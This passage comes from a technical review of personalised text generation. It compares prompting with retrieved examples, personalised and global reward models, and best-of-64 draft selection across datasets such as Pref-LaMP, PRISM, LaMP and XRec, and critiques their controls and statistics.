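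| Policy accuracy on PRISM (%) | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPL | 66.43 | 65.71 | 64.03 | 63.79 |
| Global reward model | 64.51 | 64.51 | 64.51 | 64.51 |

The global model leads at 3B and 7B. None of these gaps means much, because the test set has only one choice from each of 139 people, which gives a standard error of about four points. The gap at 7B is a single choice. The results don't show an inversion, but VPL's much lower reward accuracy did not lead to clearly lower policy accuracy.

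The global model's policy accuracy is the same to two decimal places for all four generators, so the generator's probabilities had practically no effect on the ranking. Yet its policy accuracy is 13 points lower than its reward accuracy of 77.9%. The difference must come mostly from the reward terms, because policy accuracy sums scores for fragments instead of using one score for the complete answer. The weak correlation on PRISM may reflect that sum more than how well a reward would guide a generator.

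### Do the pairs contain any personal taste?

All of the evidence on written text comes from Pref-LaMP, where a reward model can usually pick the right title without any information about the researcher. Each rejected title belongs to another paper, so the model can choose the title that fits the abstract. The global model was right 85.0% of the time, as was the most accurate personalised model, a variant of LoRe.

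The reward models may have learned to recognise titles that fit, which has little to do with taste. Such a model would do little to improve the generator, which can already write fitting titles. This is a simpler explanation for why reward accuracy failed to predict title quality. If it is right, the result would not apply to a dataset where people chose between two suitable answers because they preferred the style of one.

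Such a dataset is hard to build because the rejected title would have to suit the same abstract but not the researcher's taste, and people rarely write two titles for one paper. Language models could write the alternatives, but Rezk and colleagues had already found that machine-written titles can be recognised as such. One option would be to have models write several titles for each abstract and ask the researchers to choose among them.

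In Pref-LaMP, the preferred title in every past choice is one the researcher wrote herself, so eight choices give the generator eight samples of her writing. Prompting would lack this advantage when users choose between two machine-written answers, as they mostly do with an ordinary assistant. The better answer may be only slightly closer to the user's taste. Pref-LaMP does not test prompting for users like this.

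### How much of the gain is personal?

Rezk and colleagues did not use examples from other users as a control. Random examples from the researcher's own papers improved the 7B generator's titles by 2.0 points, and retrieval added another 1.5. Either gain could come from general information about titles or the subject rather than from her style. In the *LaMP* test that included this control, a random paper by the same author helped a small fine-tuned model no more than a random paper by someone else.

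*In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation* uses synthetic data in which any candidate answer can be the preferred one, depending on the user's preferences. A model can't succeed by recognising a generally good answer, so it has to use the feedback history in the prompt. Models without special training had trouble inferring the preferences from that history. This difficulty makes it more likely that some of the gain in Pref-LaMP comes from information that isn't personal, although choosing among synthetic answers is a different task from imitating real titles.

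The missing control affects how to interpret the gain but not its practical value. If retrieved examples improve our researcher's titles because they contain the right terms for bees, she still gets better titles. But a service that could get the same improvement from other people's papers would not need to store hers.

### A small reward model and a growing generator

The reward model stayed at half a billion parameters while the generator grew to seven billion. Prompting benefits from a larger generator because the generator processes the examples, but the reward-guided methods still relied on the same small model to predict the user's preferences. When Bose and colleagues introduced LoRe, they used features from a reward model with eight billion parameters. The crossover was observed when only the generator grew. With a larger reward model, it might occur at a larger generator size or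 not at all.

A small reward model is more practical because ARGS scores every shortlisted candidate at every step, and a 7B reward model would make generation very slow. But a study of which method uses a user's choices best should include at least one large reward model, even if no one would deploy it. Even then, with pairs that depend mostly on topic, the larger model might only get better at matching titles to abstracts.

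The titles are also very short. Eight examples of nine-word titles in a prompt show the generator the complete form of its output, while a long answer leaves much more to decide, such as what to include and in what order. Longer text would also give reward guidance more steps at which to influence the result and more chances to go wrong. Results on Pref-LaMP don't establish which effect would be larger.

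Rezk and colleagues recommend retrieved examples for generators of three billion parameters or more and say that reward modelling adds complexity without benefit at that scale. Their recommendation is well supported for people who have a record of their own writing and need to produce a similar text, though even then the advantage is modest. The researchers claimed a lead of 3 to 5 ROUGE-1 points in the first version of the paper and about 3 in the second. The second figure matches the 2.9 at 7B, but the lead at 3B is only 1.7. Their claim about reward modelling is too broad to rest on one dataset with small reward models, one method of guidance and pairs that seem to contain little personal taste.

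### Evidence from other groups

No other group appears to have repeated the Pref-LaMP experiment as of October 2026. The closest independent test is *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026). It uses questions from *LaMP-QA*, each with a list of points the asker wanted covered. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that covered these points and one that avoided them. A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it ranks the answer that covers the points higher.

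Ma and colleagues then used six reward models to improve the answers of a generator with half a billion parameters. In one test, each reward model chose the best of 16 drafts. In the other, it provided the reward for PPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the generator's weights. A larger language model, given the list of points, scored the results. The table shows how well benchmark accuracy predicted the order of the six reward models, measured by Spearman's rank correlation, which also runs from −1 to 1.

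| Benchmark | Best of 16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena-Personalized | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| PRISM-Personalized | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 | 0.37 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that their benchmark predicts how well a reward model will guide generation. It predicted this better than the two older benchmarks, but its correlations of 0.26 and 0.37 are still weak. With only six models, even a correlation of 0.8 would not be statistically significant at the 5% level. They argue that the rankings are reliable because each accuracy comes from roughly a thousand pairs. Using that many pairs makes each accuracy more precise, but the correlations are still calculated from only six models.

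These results fit the claim that reward accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the text, and they extend it beyond ARGS to two other ways of using a reward. However, the six reward models were general and received no information about the user, so the study can't show whether a more accurate personalised reward model leads to better personalised answers.

*P-Check* (Seo, 2026) trains a model to write a checklist for judging answers on a user's behalf, and reports that the resulting reward was more accurate and also led to better personalised text. This is consistent with the weak correlations, since one method can improve on both measures even if accuracy is a poor way to choose among many methods. But it is evidence against the broader view that personal rewards cannot improve what a generator writes.

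*When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025), an earlier comparison of eight methods on three datasets, was also more favourable to trained reward models. A separate reward model for each person was a strong baseline, and methods that learned from many users together improved on it by up to 6%. The poor results on PRISM may therefore be partly due to the dataset, as LoRe's success with Reddit summaries also suggests.

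Guiding generation token by token may also be part of the problem. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), a small personalised ranker improved the text much more by choosing among complete drafts than by guiding a single one. Rezk and colleagues did not test choosing among drafts because they considered it too slow for personalised text.

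## Choosing among many drafts: best-of-64 selection with a small ranker

Prompting and a trained scorer can also work together. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (September 2026), Ma, Zhang and Zhao put the user's profile in the prompt, generated 64 drafts per request with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and compared ways of picking one. For the bee abstract, the prompt would contain the three earlier papers by our researcher that BM25 ranks highest. The model samples each token at random according to its probabilities, so the 64 titles differ.

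Three of the nine datasets come from *LaMP* (headlines, scholarly titles and tweets) and three from *LaMP-QA* (long-answer questions about art, lifestyle and society). The other three come from *XRec* (Ma, Ren and Huang, 2024), in which a system explains why a user would like a book on Amazon or a business on Yelp or Google Maps.

The main measure is ROUGE-L against a reference text. The user wrote this text in only three of the nine datasets, those from *LaMP*, although Ma, Zhang and Zhao write that the user is the author in all nine. The *LaMP-QA* references are the preferred answers from *Personalized RewardBench*, which Ma and colleagues generated with Gemini-3-Flash. The *XRec* references are explanations that a language model condensed from users' reviews. On these six datasets, a high score therefore means that the draft resembles text by another language model.

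### The oracle test

An oracle calculates each draft's ROUGE-L against the reference and keeps the highest-scoring draft, which gives the best result any selector could get from the same drafts. No real service could do this, because the reference is text the user has not yet written.

Our researcher's own title for the bee abstract is "Do city bees travel further for food?". Suppose the drafts include "Foraging distances of urban honeybees" (which scores 0 against that title), "Do urban bees travel further to feed?" (0.57) and "Do city bees fly further for food?" (0.86). The oracle picks the third.

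The oracle's score rose steadily up to 64 drafts on every dataset. Ma, Zhang and Zhao had four general reward models of seven or eight billion parameters choose from the same drafts. They measured how much of the oracle's gain over a single draft each model captured. The best model captured 23% on Amazon and less than 12% on each of the other eight datasets. On art and lifestyle questions, its choice from 64 drafts was slightly worse than a single draft.

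A formula from Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, helps to interpret these shares. They approximate the average score of the chosen draft as

score(N) ≈ μ + ρ × σ × c × √(ln N)

where μ is the average score of a single draft, σ is the spread of scores among drafts, c is a constant, and ρ is the correlation between the selector's scores and the true ones. The oracle has a ρ of 1. A selector with a ρ of 0.1 gets a tenth of the oracle's gain, and one with a negative ρ does worse as the pool grows. The formula also implies diminishing returns. Going from 16 drafts to 64 increases the gain by only 22%, because √(ln 64 / ln 16) is about 1.22.

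By this formula, the general reward models' scores had a correlation of about 0.1 or less with ROUGE-L on most datasets. These low correlations don't necessarily mean the models are poor judges, because each one received the user's profile in its input. Ma and colleagues had already found that adding a raw profile makes general reward models less accurate, since these models were trained on plain requests and answers. A run without the profile would have been a useful comparison.

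The choice of measure also matters. In Ma and colleagues' best-of-16 test, where an LLM judge checked whether answers covered the asker's points, all six general reward models improved the results. The seven-billion-parameter InternLM2 model, also one of the four in the oracle comparison, raised the judge's score on society questions from 0.14 to 0.24. The generator in this test had only half a billion parameters, so its drafts probably varied more in quality. Still, a reward model can help an answer cover what someone wants to know without making its wording closer to Gemini's.

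### A ranker that reads the generator's hidden states

As a generator processes text, it computes a hidden state for each token, which in Qwen2.5-7B is a list of 3,584 numbers. The last token's hidden state reflects all the text before it, so it can serve as a summary. The ranker joins the summaries of the request, the user's profile and the draft into a list of 10,752 numbers. A small network reduces this list to 256 numbers, transforms those once more and outputs a score. Nearly all of the network's 2.8 million parameters are in the first step (10,752 × 256 is about 2.75 million).

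All users share the same ranker. Its only information about a particular user is the hidden state of the profile, so a new user doesn't have to make any choices first.

To train the ranker, Ma, Zhang and Zhao had the generator write 64 drafts for each training request and calculated each draft's ROUGE-L against the reference. They standardised the scores within each pool by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. If the three bee titles above were the whole pool, the average would be 0.48 and the standard deviation 0.36, giving targets of −1.34, 0.27 and 1.07. The ranker learns to predict these targets by minimising the squared error. Standardising removes differences in difficulty between requests, which don't matter when choosing among drafts for the same request.

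All 64 drafts respond to the same abstract, so the ranker can't rely on matching topics, as it could in Pref-LaMP, and has to learn finer distinctions. The labels still aren't users' choices, because nobody asked the researchers which of the 64 titles they preferred.

The ranker's training objective and size made little difference. Six objectives, including the Bradley–Terry loss, gave scores within 1.2 points of each other on every dataset (ROUGE scores from here on are multiplied by 100). Varying the ranker's size from one million to 30 million parameters changed scores by at most 0.6 points.

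### How well the ranker chooses

The table gives ROUGE-L scores for the draft the ranker chose from 64 and for a single answer that the ranker steered during generation. The last column shows by how much an eight-billion-parameter reward model, fine-tuned for each dataset, outperformed the largest version of the ranker.

| Dataset | Best general reward model, share of oracle gain | One steered answer | Ranker, best of 64 | Lead of fine-tuned 8B model |
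|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 4% | 13.6 | 15.9 | 1.2 |
| Scholarly titles | 2% | 38.2 | 39.6 | 1.9 |
| Tweets | 8% | 42.6 | 41.2 | 2.6 |
| Art questions | −5% | 14.3 | 15.5 | 0.6 |
| Lifestyle questions | −5% | 13.3 | 14.9 | 0.4 |
| Society questions | 0% | 14.0 | 15.0 | 1.1 |
| Amazon explanations | 23% | 20.0 | 26.5 | 0.4 |
| Yelp explanations | 6% | 17.0 | 19.2 | 0.6 |
| Google explanations | 11% | 13.6 | 16.9 | 0.8 |

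The ranker beat the best general reward model on all nine datasets, by 1.0 (tweets) to 4.8 points (Amazon). This is not very surprising because, unlike the reward models, the ranker was trained on the test measure with drafts from the same generator.

The fine-tuned model is a fairer comparison because it was trained on the same pools with the same objective. It scored higher on all nine datasets, although it was trained on only eight drafts per request. The largest ranker, with 30 million parameters, achieved 45% (tweets) to 94% (Amazon) of the fine-tuned model's gain over a single draft. The fine-tuned model's lead was largest on headlines, titles and tweets, the only datasets where users wrote the references. One possible reason is that a single hidden state preserves the gist of a draft better than its exact wording, while a model that reads the whole text can still use the wording.

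Some of these differences are uncertain because Ma, Zhang and Zhao trained each model once and the three *LaMP-QA* test sets contain only 77, 99 and 108 questions. A half-point lead on those test sets means little.

The paper also compares users with different amounts of history. The titles the ranker chose scored 36.9 for researchers with 25 to 49 past papers and 41.0 for those with at least 100. The paper gives no single-draft scores for these groups, so the rise could come from better retrieval, better selection or titles that are easier to predict.

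### Steering one answer instead of choosing from 64

The ranker can also guide a single answer. At each step, the system calculates which small change to the hidden state would raise the ranker's score, and the generator's output layer converts this direction into a bonus or penalty for every possible next token. The system applies these adjustments only when the generator is uncertain, which it measures by entropy:

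H = −Σ p × ln p

where p is the probability of each possible token. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, below the threshold of 1, so the generator's first choice stands. Four equally likely tokens give 1.39, and the system multiplies the adjustments by 5 × (1.39 − 1) / (8 − 1), or 0.28, before adding them to the generator's own scores.

On seven datasets, the steered answer scored between a single draft and the ranker's choice from four drafts. It scored lower than a single draft on headlines (13.6 against 14.4), but on tweets it scored higher than the ranker's choice from 64.

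Even these modest gains may have little to do with the ranker. A steered answer always uses the highest-scoring token, while the drafts are sampled randomly, which tends to produce less predictable words. The paper doesn't report the obvious control, an answer that always uses the generator's top token without the ranker. In the closest test it reports, cutting the steering strength to a fifth left scores the same or higher on eight of the nine datasets, so most of the improvement over a random draft probably comes from removing the randomness.

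The same issue affects the best-of-64 results. For titles, the drafts selected from 64 random samples scored only 1.4 points higher than a single answer generated without random sampling. For tweets, selection didn't fully recover the drop in score caused by random sampling.

### How much of the oracle's gain is luck?

Ma, Zhang and Zhao conclude from the oracle test that the generator can already write well-personalised answers and that the difficulty is finding them, but an oracle would show a gain even if every draft suited the user equally well. If our researcher would be happy with any of the 64 titles, some would still share more words with hers by chance, and the oracle would keep the one that shared the most. If scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of 64 is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. Larger pools make a lucky match more likely, so luck alone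 could make the oracle's score rise steadily with pool size.

One way to look for luck is to score the same drafts by a second measure. BLEU checks how many of a draft's single words and runs of two, three and four words also appear in the reference. It can disagree with ROUGE-L even on short titles:

- "Do city bees fly further for food?" scores 86 on ROUGE-L, but it shares no run of four words with our researcher's title.
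- "Bees travel further for food in cities" scores 71 on ROUGE-L and shares two runs of four words, so BLEU ranks it higher, although it isn't even a question.

In the experiment, the two measures chose the same best draft in only 12% to 37% of pools, depending on the dataset. Two unrelated rankings of 64 drafts would share a top choice about 1.6% of the time, so the measures are clearly related. But both count words shared with one reference, and some of their agreement could be luck too.

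Within a pool, the correlation between BLEU and ROUGE-L was 0.52 for titles and 0.38 for Google explanations. By Zhang and He's formula, a selector that picked perfectly by ROUGE-L would get only about half of the available BLEU gain for titles, and less than two-fifths for Google. Much of the oracle's gain is specific to the measure, so even a selector that knew exactly what the user wanted would probably not capture all of it. The low shares of this gain that general reward models capture make them look worse than they are.

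Luck doesn't explain all of the gain, however. The ranker was trained only on ROUGE-L, yet its choices also scored higher on BLEU than those of any general reward model on all nine datasets (6.7 against 5.9 for titles, multiplied by 100). Zhang and He used an embedding-based measure to check the headlines chosen by a ROUGE oracle. A random draft scored 37.2 and the oracle's choice from 30 drafts scored 41.0, so the drafts with more matching words also tended to be closer in meaning.

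Neither check shows whether users would prefer the chosen drafts, and Ma, Zhang and Zhao leave a human study to future work. ROUGE-L is also questionable for the *XRec* datasets. Ma, Ren and Huang had rejected ROUGE and BLEU because these metrics miss paraphrases.

### Personalised reward models on XRec

Each *LaMP* or *LaMP-QA* request in the experiment belongs to a different person, but *XRec* has several interactions for each user, so Ma, Zhang and Zhao could use *XRec* to compare the ranker with methods that learn from an individual's preferences. For each test user, they generated drafts for up to eight past interactions and formed preference pairs, treating the draft with the higher ROUGE-L as the preferred one. Users did not choose the preferred drafts here or in the ranker's training.

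PAL, PReF, LoRe and VPL each learned a user's parameters from the pairs. GPO, a small transformer, read the user's labelled examples together with the new drafts. SynthesizeMe, the persona-prompted judge, used Llama-3.1-8B to compare the drafts in a knockout tournament. The ranker received only a written summary of the user. These are the ROUGE-L scores of the drafts each method chose from the same pools of 64:

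| Method | Amazon | Yelp | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | 26.9 | 19.6 | 17.4 |
| Ranker | 26.4 | 19.1 | 16.9 |
| VPL | 26.3 | 19.2 | 17.0 |
| PAL | 26.0 | 19.0 | 16.1 |
| PReF | 26.0 | 17.9 | 15.3 |
| LoRe | 25.0 | 18.0 | 15.4 |
| SynthesizeMe | 19.6 | 16.9 | 13.8 |

GPO scored highest on all three datasets, about half a point above the ranker. The ranker and VPL scored nearly the same, although the ranker had no preference pairs from the user. It had, however, been trained on ROUGE-L labels for many users' interactions, and in this comparison those users included the test users.

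SynthesizeMe captured only 1% to 2% of the oracle's gain, so its choices were close to random. The same judge without a persona did about as well. Zhang and He's persona-prompted judge, built on Qwen3-4B, was also close to random, agreeing with ROUGE on 49.9% of headline pairs. Neither judge was trained on ROUGE labels, unlike all the other methods in the table. These results show that a persona doesn't help a language model predict small differences in word overlap, but predicting which draft a person would like is a different task.

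### Using someone else's parameters

Ma, Zhang and Zhao also gave each user another user's fitted parameters or labelled examples. This changed the score of the chosen drafts by at most 0.08 points (0.0008 on the original scale) for every trained method, including the ranker. On Amazon, the ranker's choice scored roughly seven points higher than a single draft, so only about 1% of that gain could have depended on whose information the ranker had.

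This is a strong result from an unusually direct control, and it agrees with the Pref-LaMP finding that a global reward model and the best personalised ones led to equally good titles. A personalised reward model can beat a plain generator for reasons unrelated to the person, and comparing it with an unpersonalised baseline won't reveal this.

Ma, Zhang and Zhao attribute the result to the profile in the generator's prompt. They argue that it had already personalised the drafts, so the scorer only had to recognise which one came closest to the user's text. This is plausible, but the swap can't show how much the profile in the prompt contributed, because it changed only the information given to the scorer.

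Another possible explanation is the style of the references. A language model wrote all the *XRec* explanations, following an instruction to say in at most 50 words why the user would interact with the item. A ranker could gain a lot by learning their typical length and phrasing, which would work equally well for every user. In the original *XRec* experiments, removing the written user profile lowered the BERTScore on Amazon only from 0.412 to 0.411. This suggests that the written profile mattered little, although the system still had personal information from a vector based on the user's past interactions.

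An experimenter could tell the two explanations apart by generating the drafts with another user's profile in the prompt, or with none, and then selecting among them as before. If the prompt personalises the drafts, the scores should fall substantially. The test would be most informative on headlines, titles and tweets, where the users wrote the references. Wu and colleagues' earlier experiments swapping *LaMP* histories suggest that prompts carry personal information on most of those tasks, though for titles much of that information may be vocabulary.

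### When each user has a separate scorer

Zhang and He's results suggest that a personal scorer can help when users have long histories. They generated 30 drafts per request with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on five tasks from LaMP and LongLaMP, using the 20 or 30 users with the longest histories for each task. Each user had a separate scorer, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with an adapter trained on that user's data to predict the ROUGE scores of drafts of texts the user had already written. They also trained a global scorer on all users' data together.

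For scholarly titles, with a written persona in the prompt, a random draft scored 38.1 on the average of ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L. The global scorer's choice scored 37.6, the best personal scorer's choice 43.0 and the oracle's choice 47.7. The best personal scorer therefore achieved about half of the oracle's gain over a random draft, while the global scorer gave no improvement.

The two scorers also differed in how they learned. The best personal scorer predicts both a score and the uncertainty of that score, with the training penalty

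½ ln σ² + (y − m)² / (2σ²)

where y is the draft's actual ROUGE score, m is the prediction and σ² is the predicted uncertainty. If a draft is hard to predict, the model can raise σ², which makes the error on that draft count for less. An additional penalty helps the scorer rank the best drafts correctly. A personal scorer trained with ordinary squared error and the same ranking penalty reached only 39.8. Of the 5.4 points between the global scorer and the best personal one, 3.2 therefore came from modelling uncertainty. Zhang and He did not report a global scorer trained in this way, nor did they swap scorers between users.

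Their set-up that combines a persona with retrieved examples also gives odd results. For headlines, a random draft scored 11.2 with only a persona in the prompt, about 13 with only retrieved examples, and 37.6 with both. A jump that large may mean the correct headline sometimes appeared in the prompt. Their highest figure, 84% of the oracle's gain on product reviews, comes from this combined set-up, so the persona-only results are safer to rely on.

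A separate scorer also needs a lot of data. On headlines, a random draft scored about 12.8, while the draft chosen by the personal scorer got 13.0 with a tenth of each user's training data, 14.1 with half and 17.9 with all of it. These were the users with the longest histories, so the need for data may explain why up to eight interactions per user made so little difference on *XRec*.

### What a scorer adds to a good prompt

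Scholarly titles show most clearly that a trained scorer can improve on a prompt that already contains the user's history, because the researchers wrote the reference titles themselves and the prompt included retrieved papers. The shared ranker's choice from 64 drafts scored 1.4 points higher than one steered answer, and the fine-tuned reward model added about 1.9 more. The combined gain is roughly what retrieved examples added to the 7B generator in Pref-LaMP, although the two experiments use different versions of ROUGE and different prompts.

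The scorer doesn't have to be personal to do this. If our researcher joined a service with a shared ranker, her old papers would go into the prompt and the ranker would work from her first request, without collecting her choices or fitting a model to her. It might be worth training a separate scorer once she had a long record, but Zhang and He's experiment doesn't show how much of its advantage would remain over an equally well-trained shared one.

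Both kinds of scorer learned from existing texts, such as a researcher's real titles. A service that helps people write titles, emails or reviews can collect such texts as its users finish their work. A service that gives advice usually can't, so its scorer would have to learn from people's choices between drafts. These choices are harder to collect and contain less information than a finished text.

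## Predicting which answer a user prefers: prompted judges against trained reward models

Choosing among drafts depends on predicting which of two existing answers a person would prefer. A prompted judge and a personalised reward model can both use the same past choices, so measuring their accuracy on new pairs directly compares prompting with training.

### How SynthesizeMe builds a judge's prompt

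Adding a user's past choices to an LLM judge's prompt doesn't explain why the user made them. If our researcher picked "Do city bees travel further for food?" over "Foraging distances of urban honeybees", she may have liked the question form, the plain words or both. SynthesizeMe generates possible reasons and checks them against her other choices.

In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) first set aside some of the user's choices for checking. For each remaining choice, a language model sees the two answers but not the user's pick. It speculates about which one the user might prefer and why, then predicts the pick. The system discards any explanation that led to a wrong prediction. It repeats this ten times with different random subsets of the choices and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts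 the choices set aside.

The model then reads these explanations and writes a persona, a short description of the user's tastes. The developers run an automatic search once to find the instruction for writing personas, then use that instruction for everyone. Finally, the model goes through the past choices again with the persona in its prompt. The system tries ten sets of worked examples and keeps the set that best predicts the choices set aside. The judge's prompt contains the persona and the chosen set of examples.

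The check is weak for users with few pairs. Half of a user's pairs go into building the prompt, 20% into checking it and the remaining 30% into testing it. In one of the two test sets, the median user has only seven pairs, which leaves one or two for checking. With only one pair to check against, a useless explanation would still predict the user's choice correctly half the time, so at least one of ten attempts would almost certainly pass.

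### Which pairs the judges had to rank

One test set comes from PRISM and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a request to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Ryan and colleagues kept users with at least five preference pairs. They used GPT-4o-mini to remove requests where personal taste doesn't matter, such as sorting a list of numbers. They also had five language models judge each pair without information about the user, and removed the pairs on which all five agreed. This left 1,338 of Chatbot Arena's 33,000 pairs, from 131 users, and 16,705 of PRISM's 68,371, from about 720 users. They used half of the users for testing.

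The last filter puts prompted judges at a disadvantage because it removes the pairs that strong judges easily get right. One of the five models used for filtering, Llama-3.3-70B, was also one of the judges tested, and none of the five was a trained reward model. The results therefore probably understate how well a prompted judge would do on ordinary requests, and may overstate the advantage of trained models.

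### Accuracy by model size

The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama models of three sizes. The "plain" judge gets only the conversation and the two answers. The "memory" judge also gets a running list of facts about the user, modelled on ChatGPT's memory feature.

| Method | Arena, 3B | Arena, 8B | Arena, 70B | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 54.2 | 53.7 | 56.7 | 51.7 | 52.8 | 54.4 |
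| Judge with memory | 52.3 | 58.1 | 57.6 | 50.9 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| Judge with selected examples | 53.2 | 55.1 | 62.0 | 51.7 | 54.9 | 57.8 |
| Judge with full SynthesizeMe prompt | 54.8 | 61.6 | 62.0 | 52.1 | 55.2 | 57.0 |
| GPO | 53.9 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 55.3 | 56.5 | 55.7 |
| VPL | 56.7 | 54.9 | – | 58.3 | 58.2 | – |
| PAL | 60.6 | 56.7 | – | 56.8 | 54.2 | – |
| Global reward model | 69.0 | 68.3 | 71.5 | 61.7 | 64.3 | 63.5 |

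The 95% margins on Chatbot Arena are about four points for the judges and five to six for most of the trained models. On PRISM, they are between one and two points.

None of the prompts made much difference with the 3B model, but with the 70B model, selected examples raised accuracy by 5.3 points on Chatbot Arena and 3.4 on PRISM. This resembles the Pref-LaMP result, where examples helped only once the generator was large enough to use them.

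The persona contributed little with the 70B model. Examples alone matched the full prompt on Chatbot Arena and slightly beat it on PRISM, while a persona without examples scored 53.7% and 53.8%, below the plain judge on both. The personas may have been too generic. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a language model, so Ryan and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether each persona matched that participant's statement. For personas written by the 70B model, it found a match 56% of the time, compared with 46% to 47% when the statement came from a random participant.

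The global reward model beat every prompted judge and every personalised reward model at all three sizes, although it had no information about the individual user. Ryan and colleagues had filtered the pairs to keep those on which people might reasonably disagree, but the final filter measured disagreement between language models. People may still have agreed on many of these pairs, in ways that a reward model could learn from other people's votes. Adding SynthesizeMe prompts to the trained model changed its accuracy by less than the margin of error in most cases. The best result for this combination was 72.2%, at 70B on Chatbot Arena.

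The global model also trained on much more data: the unfiltered datasets, with about 23,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena and 43,500 from PRISM. GPO, VPL and PAL need several choices from each user and appear to have trained only on the filtered sets. The filtered Chatbot Arena set has only 23 training users. Their low scores are therefore weak evidence of how well these methods could perform with thousands of users.

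Newer prompted judges narrow the gap with trained reward models on Chatbot Arena but not on PRISM. With no information about the user, Gemini-2.5-Pro matched the 8B global reward model on Chatbot Arena, at 68.1%, and scored 56.5% on PRISM. Ryan and colleagues suspect that Google trained it on the public Chatbot Arena data. The SynthesizeMe prompt lowered Gemini's score to 66.4% on Chatbot Arena and raised it to 57.8% on PRISM. The prompt raised scores in 12 of 14 cases across seven newer judges and both datasets, usually by one to three points.

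### GPO: a network trained to read choices

GPO also takes a user's choices as context, but as vectors instead of text. *Group Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it to predict groups' preferences, such as their answers to survey questions, and Ryan and colleagues adapted it to preference pairs.

A language model converts each request and its two answers into a single vector. Each past pair of answers is labelled 0 if the user preferred the first answer and 1 if they preferred the second. A small transformer receives the vectors and labels of the past pairs, along with the vectors of new pairs, and predicts the labels of the new pairs.

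Training repeats this task for many users. Each step splits one user's pairs at random into some with visible labels and some with hidden ones, then adjusts the transformer to predict the hidden labels better. The transformer thus learns how choices relate to each other across people. For our researcher, the system would take in her three title choices and a new pair, then predict her preference in one pass with no fitting. The order of her choices would not affect the prediction, because the transformer receives no information about it.

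GPO needs enough training users to learn this. In Ma, Zhang and Zhao's tests, it was the best method for choosing among 64 drafts, where it could learn from many users' labelled drafts. In Ryan and colleagues' tests, it beat the full SynthesizeMe prompt on PRISM with the 3B and 8B models, but not on Chatbot Arena, which had few training users.

### Updating the reward model on the user's choices

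A reward model can also take a user's past pairs as text input when it scores a new answer. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, trained small reward models this way and tested whether they used the labels. They swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in some of the past pairs, which should have reversed the user's preference between the two new answers. Only 14% of the previously correct predictions changed. The models did use the pairs in some way, since adding them raised accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97% in one case. But accuracy on new data was only 53%, which suggests that the model had mostly memorised its training examples.

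Their alternative, P-TTT, uses the past pairs to change some of the reward model's weights at the time of use, a technique called test-time training. For each pair, the system takes the vector that represents the preferred answer (k⁺) and the vector that represents the rejected one (k⁻) inside the model. It then updates a weight matrix W:

W_new = W_old + η × v × (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

Here η is the step size, and v is a direction that the model associates with a higher reward. When the model scores a new answer with vector k, the update adds an amount proportional to (k⁺ − k⁻) · k, summed over the past pairs. An answer's score rises if it resembles the user's preferred answers more than the rejected ones.

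Our researcher's three choices had differences of (1, −1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) on the question and technical features, which add up to (2, 0). In this simplified picture, a new title that is a plain question, with features (1, 0), gets a bonus of 2 steps, and a technical one, with features (0, 1), gets none. The sum points in the same direction as the first step in fitting her weights earlier. Developers train P-TTT's whole reward model in advance so that one such step per pair gives good predictions, without continuing to an exact fit. The system can then drop the past pairs from the input and score answers without further training.

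Reversing the labels changes the sum to (−2, 0) and turns the bonus into a penalty. Under the same swap test, 78% of P-TTT's correct predictions changed. Much of this follows from the design, so accuracy on new pairs is better evidence. The table gives that accuracy in percent for reward models built on Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, in that order. PLUS trains a language model to write a summary of the user, which the reward model takes as input.

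| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global reward model | 49.9 / 49.9 | 58.4 / 58.5 | 48.8 / 50.0 |
| Past pairs as text | 53.3 / 51.9 | 60.5 / 60.1 | 51.1 / 56.0 |
| Summary (PLUS) | 51.8 / 51.4 | 58.9 / 58.7 | 50.7 / 50.8 |
| GPO | 50.5 / 50.8 | 55.4 / 56.6 | 50.3 / 50.1 |
| Meta reward modelling | 69.6 / 70.7 | 59.4 / 62.3 | 58.2 / 57.4 |
| P-TTT | 75.4 / 74.5 | 64.0 / 64.6 | 61.3 / 62.5 |

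P-TTT used four past pairs for each prediction and came first in every column. It beat supplying the pairs as text by more than 20 points on UF-P-2 but by only about four on UF-P-4.

All the users were simulated. UF-P-2 has two types of user, one who always prefers the more helpful answer and one who always prefers the more honest answer, according to existing ratings. UF-P-4 adds two more, one who prefers answers that follow instructions and one who prefers truthful answers. The same types appear in training and testing, so the model only has to recognise a familiar type from four choices. PersonalLLM, also used to test LoRe, is more varied and has 20 new users in the test, but they too never deviate from their rules.

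The results are also weak evidence about larger models. When Wang and colleagues explicitly instructed the 0.5B model to pay attention to the labels, its accuracy rose slightly on UF-P-2, from 53.3% to 54.0%, and fell on UF-P-4, from 60.5% to 58.8%. A model of that size follows instructions poorly, and Wang and colleagues did not test a large prompted judge, which might use the labels without any change to its weights.

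### Writing an evaluation before scoring

P-GenRM (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a language model that explains its evaluation before it gives a score. It reads three of the user's past choices and the new request, writes a persona and a list of criteria weighted for that request, and then scores both answers against the criteria. The criteria can change with the subject. For one PRISM participant, it assigned 30 of 100 points to helpfulness and 10 to creativity when evaluating music recommendations, but assigned 15 points to philosophical engagement for a question about moral responsibility.

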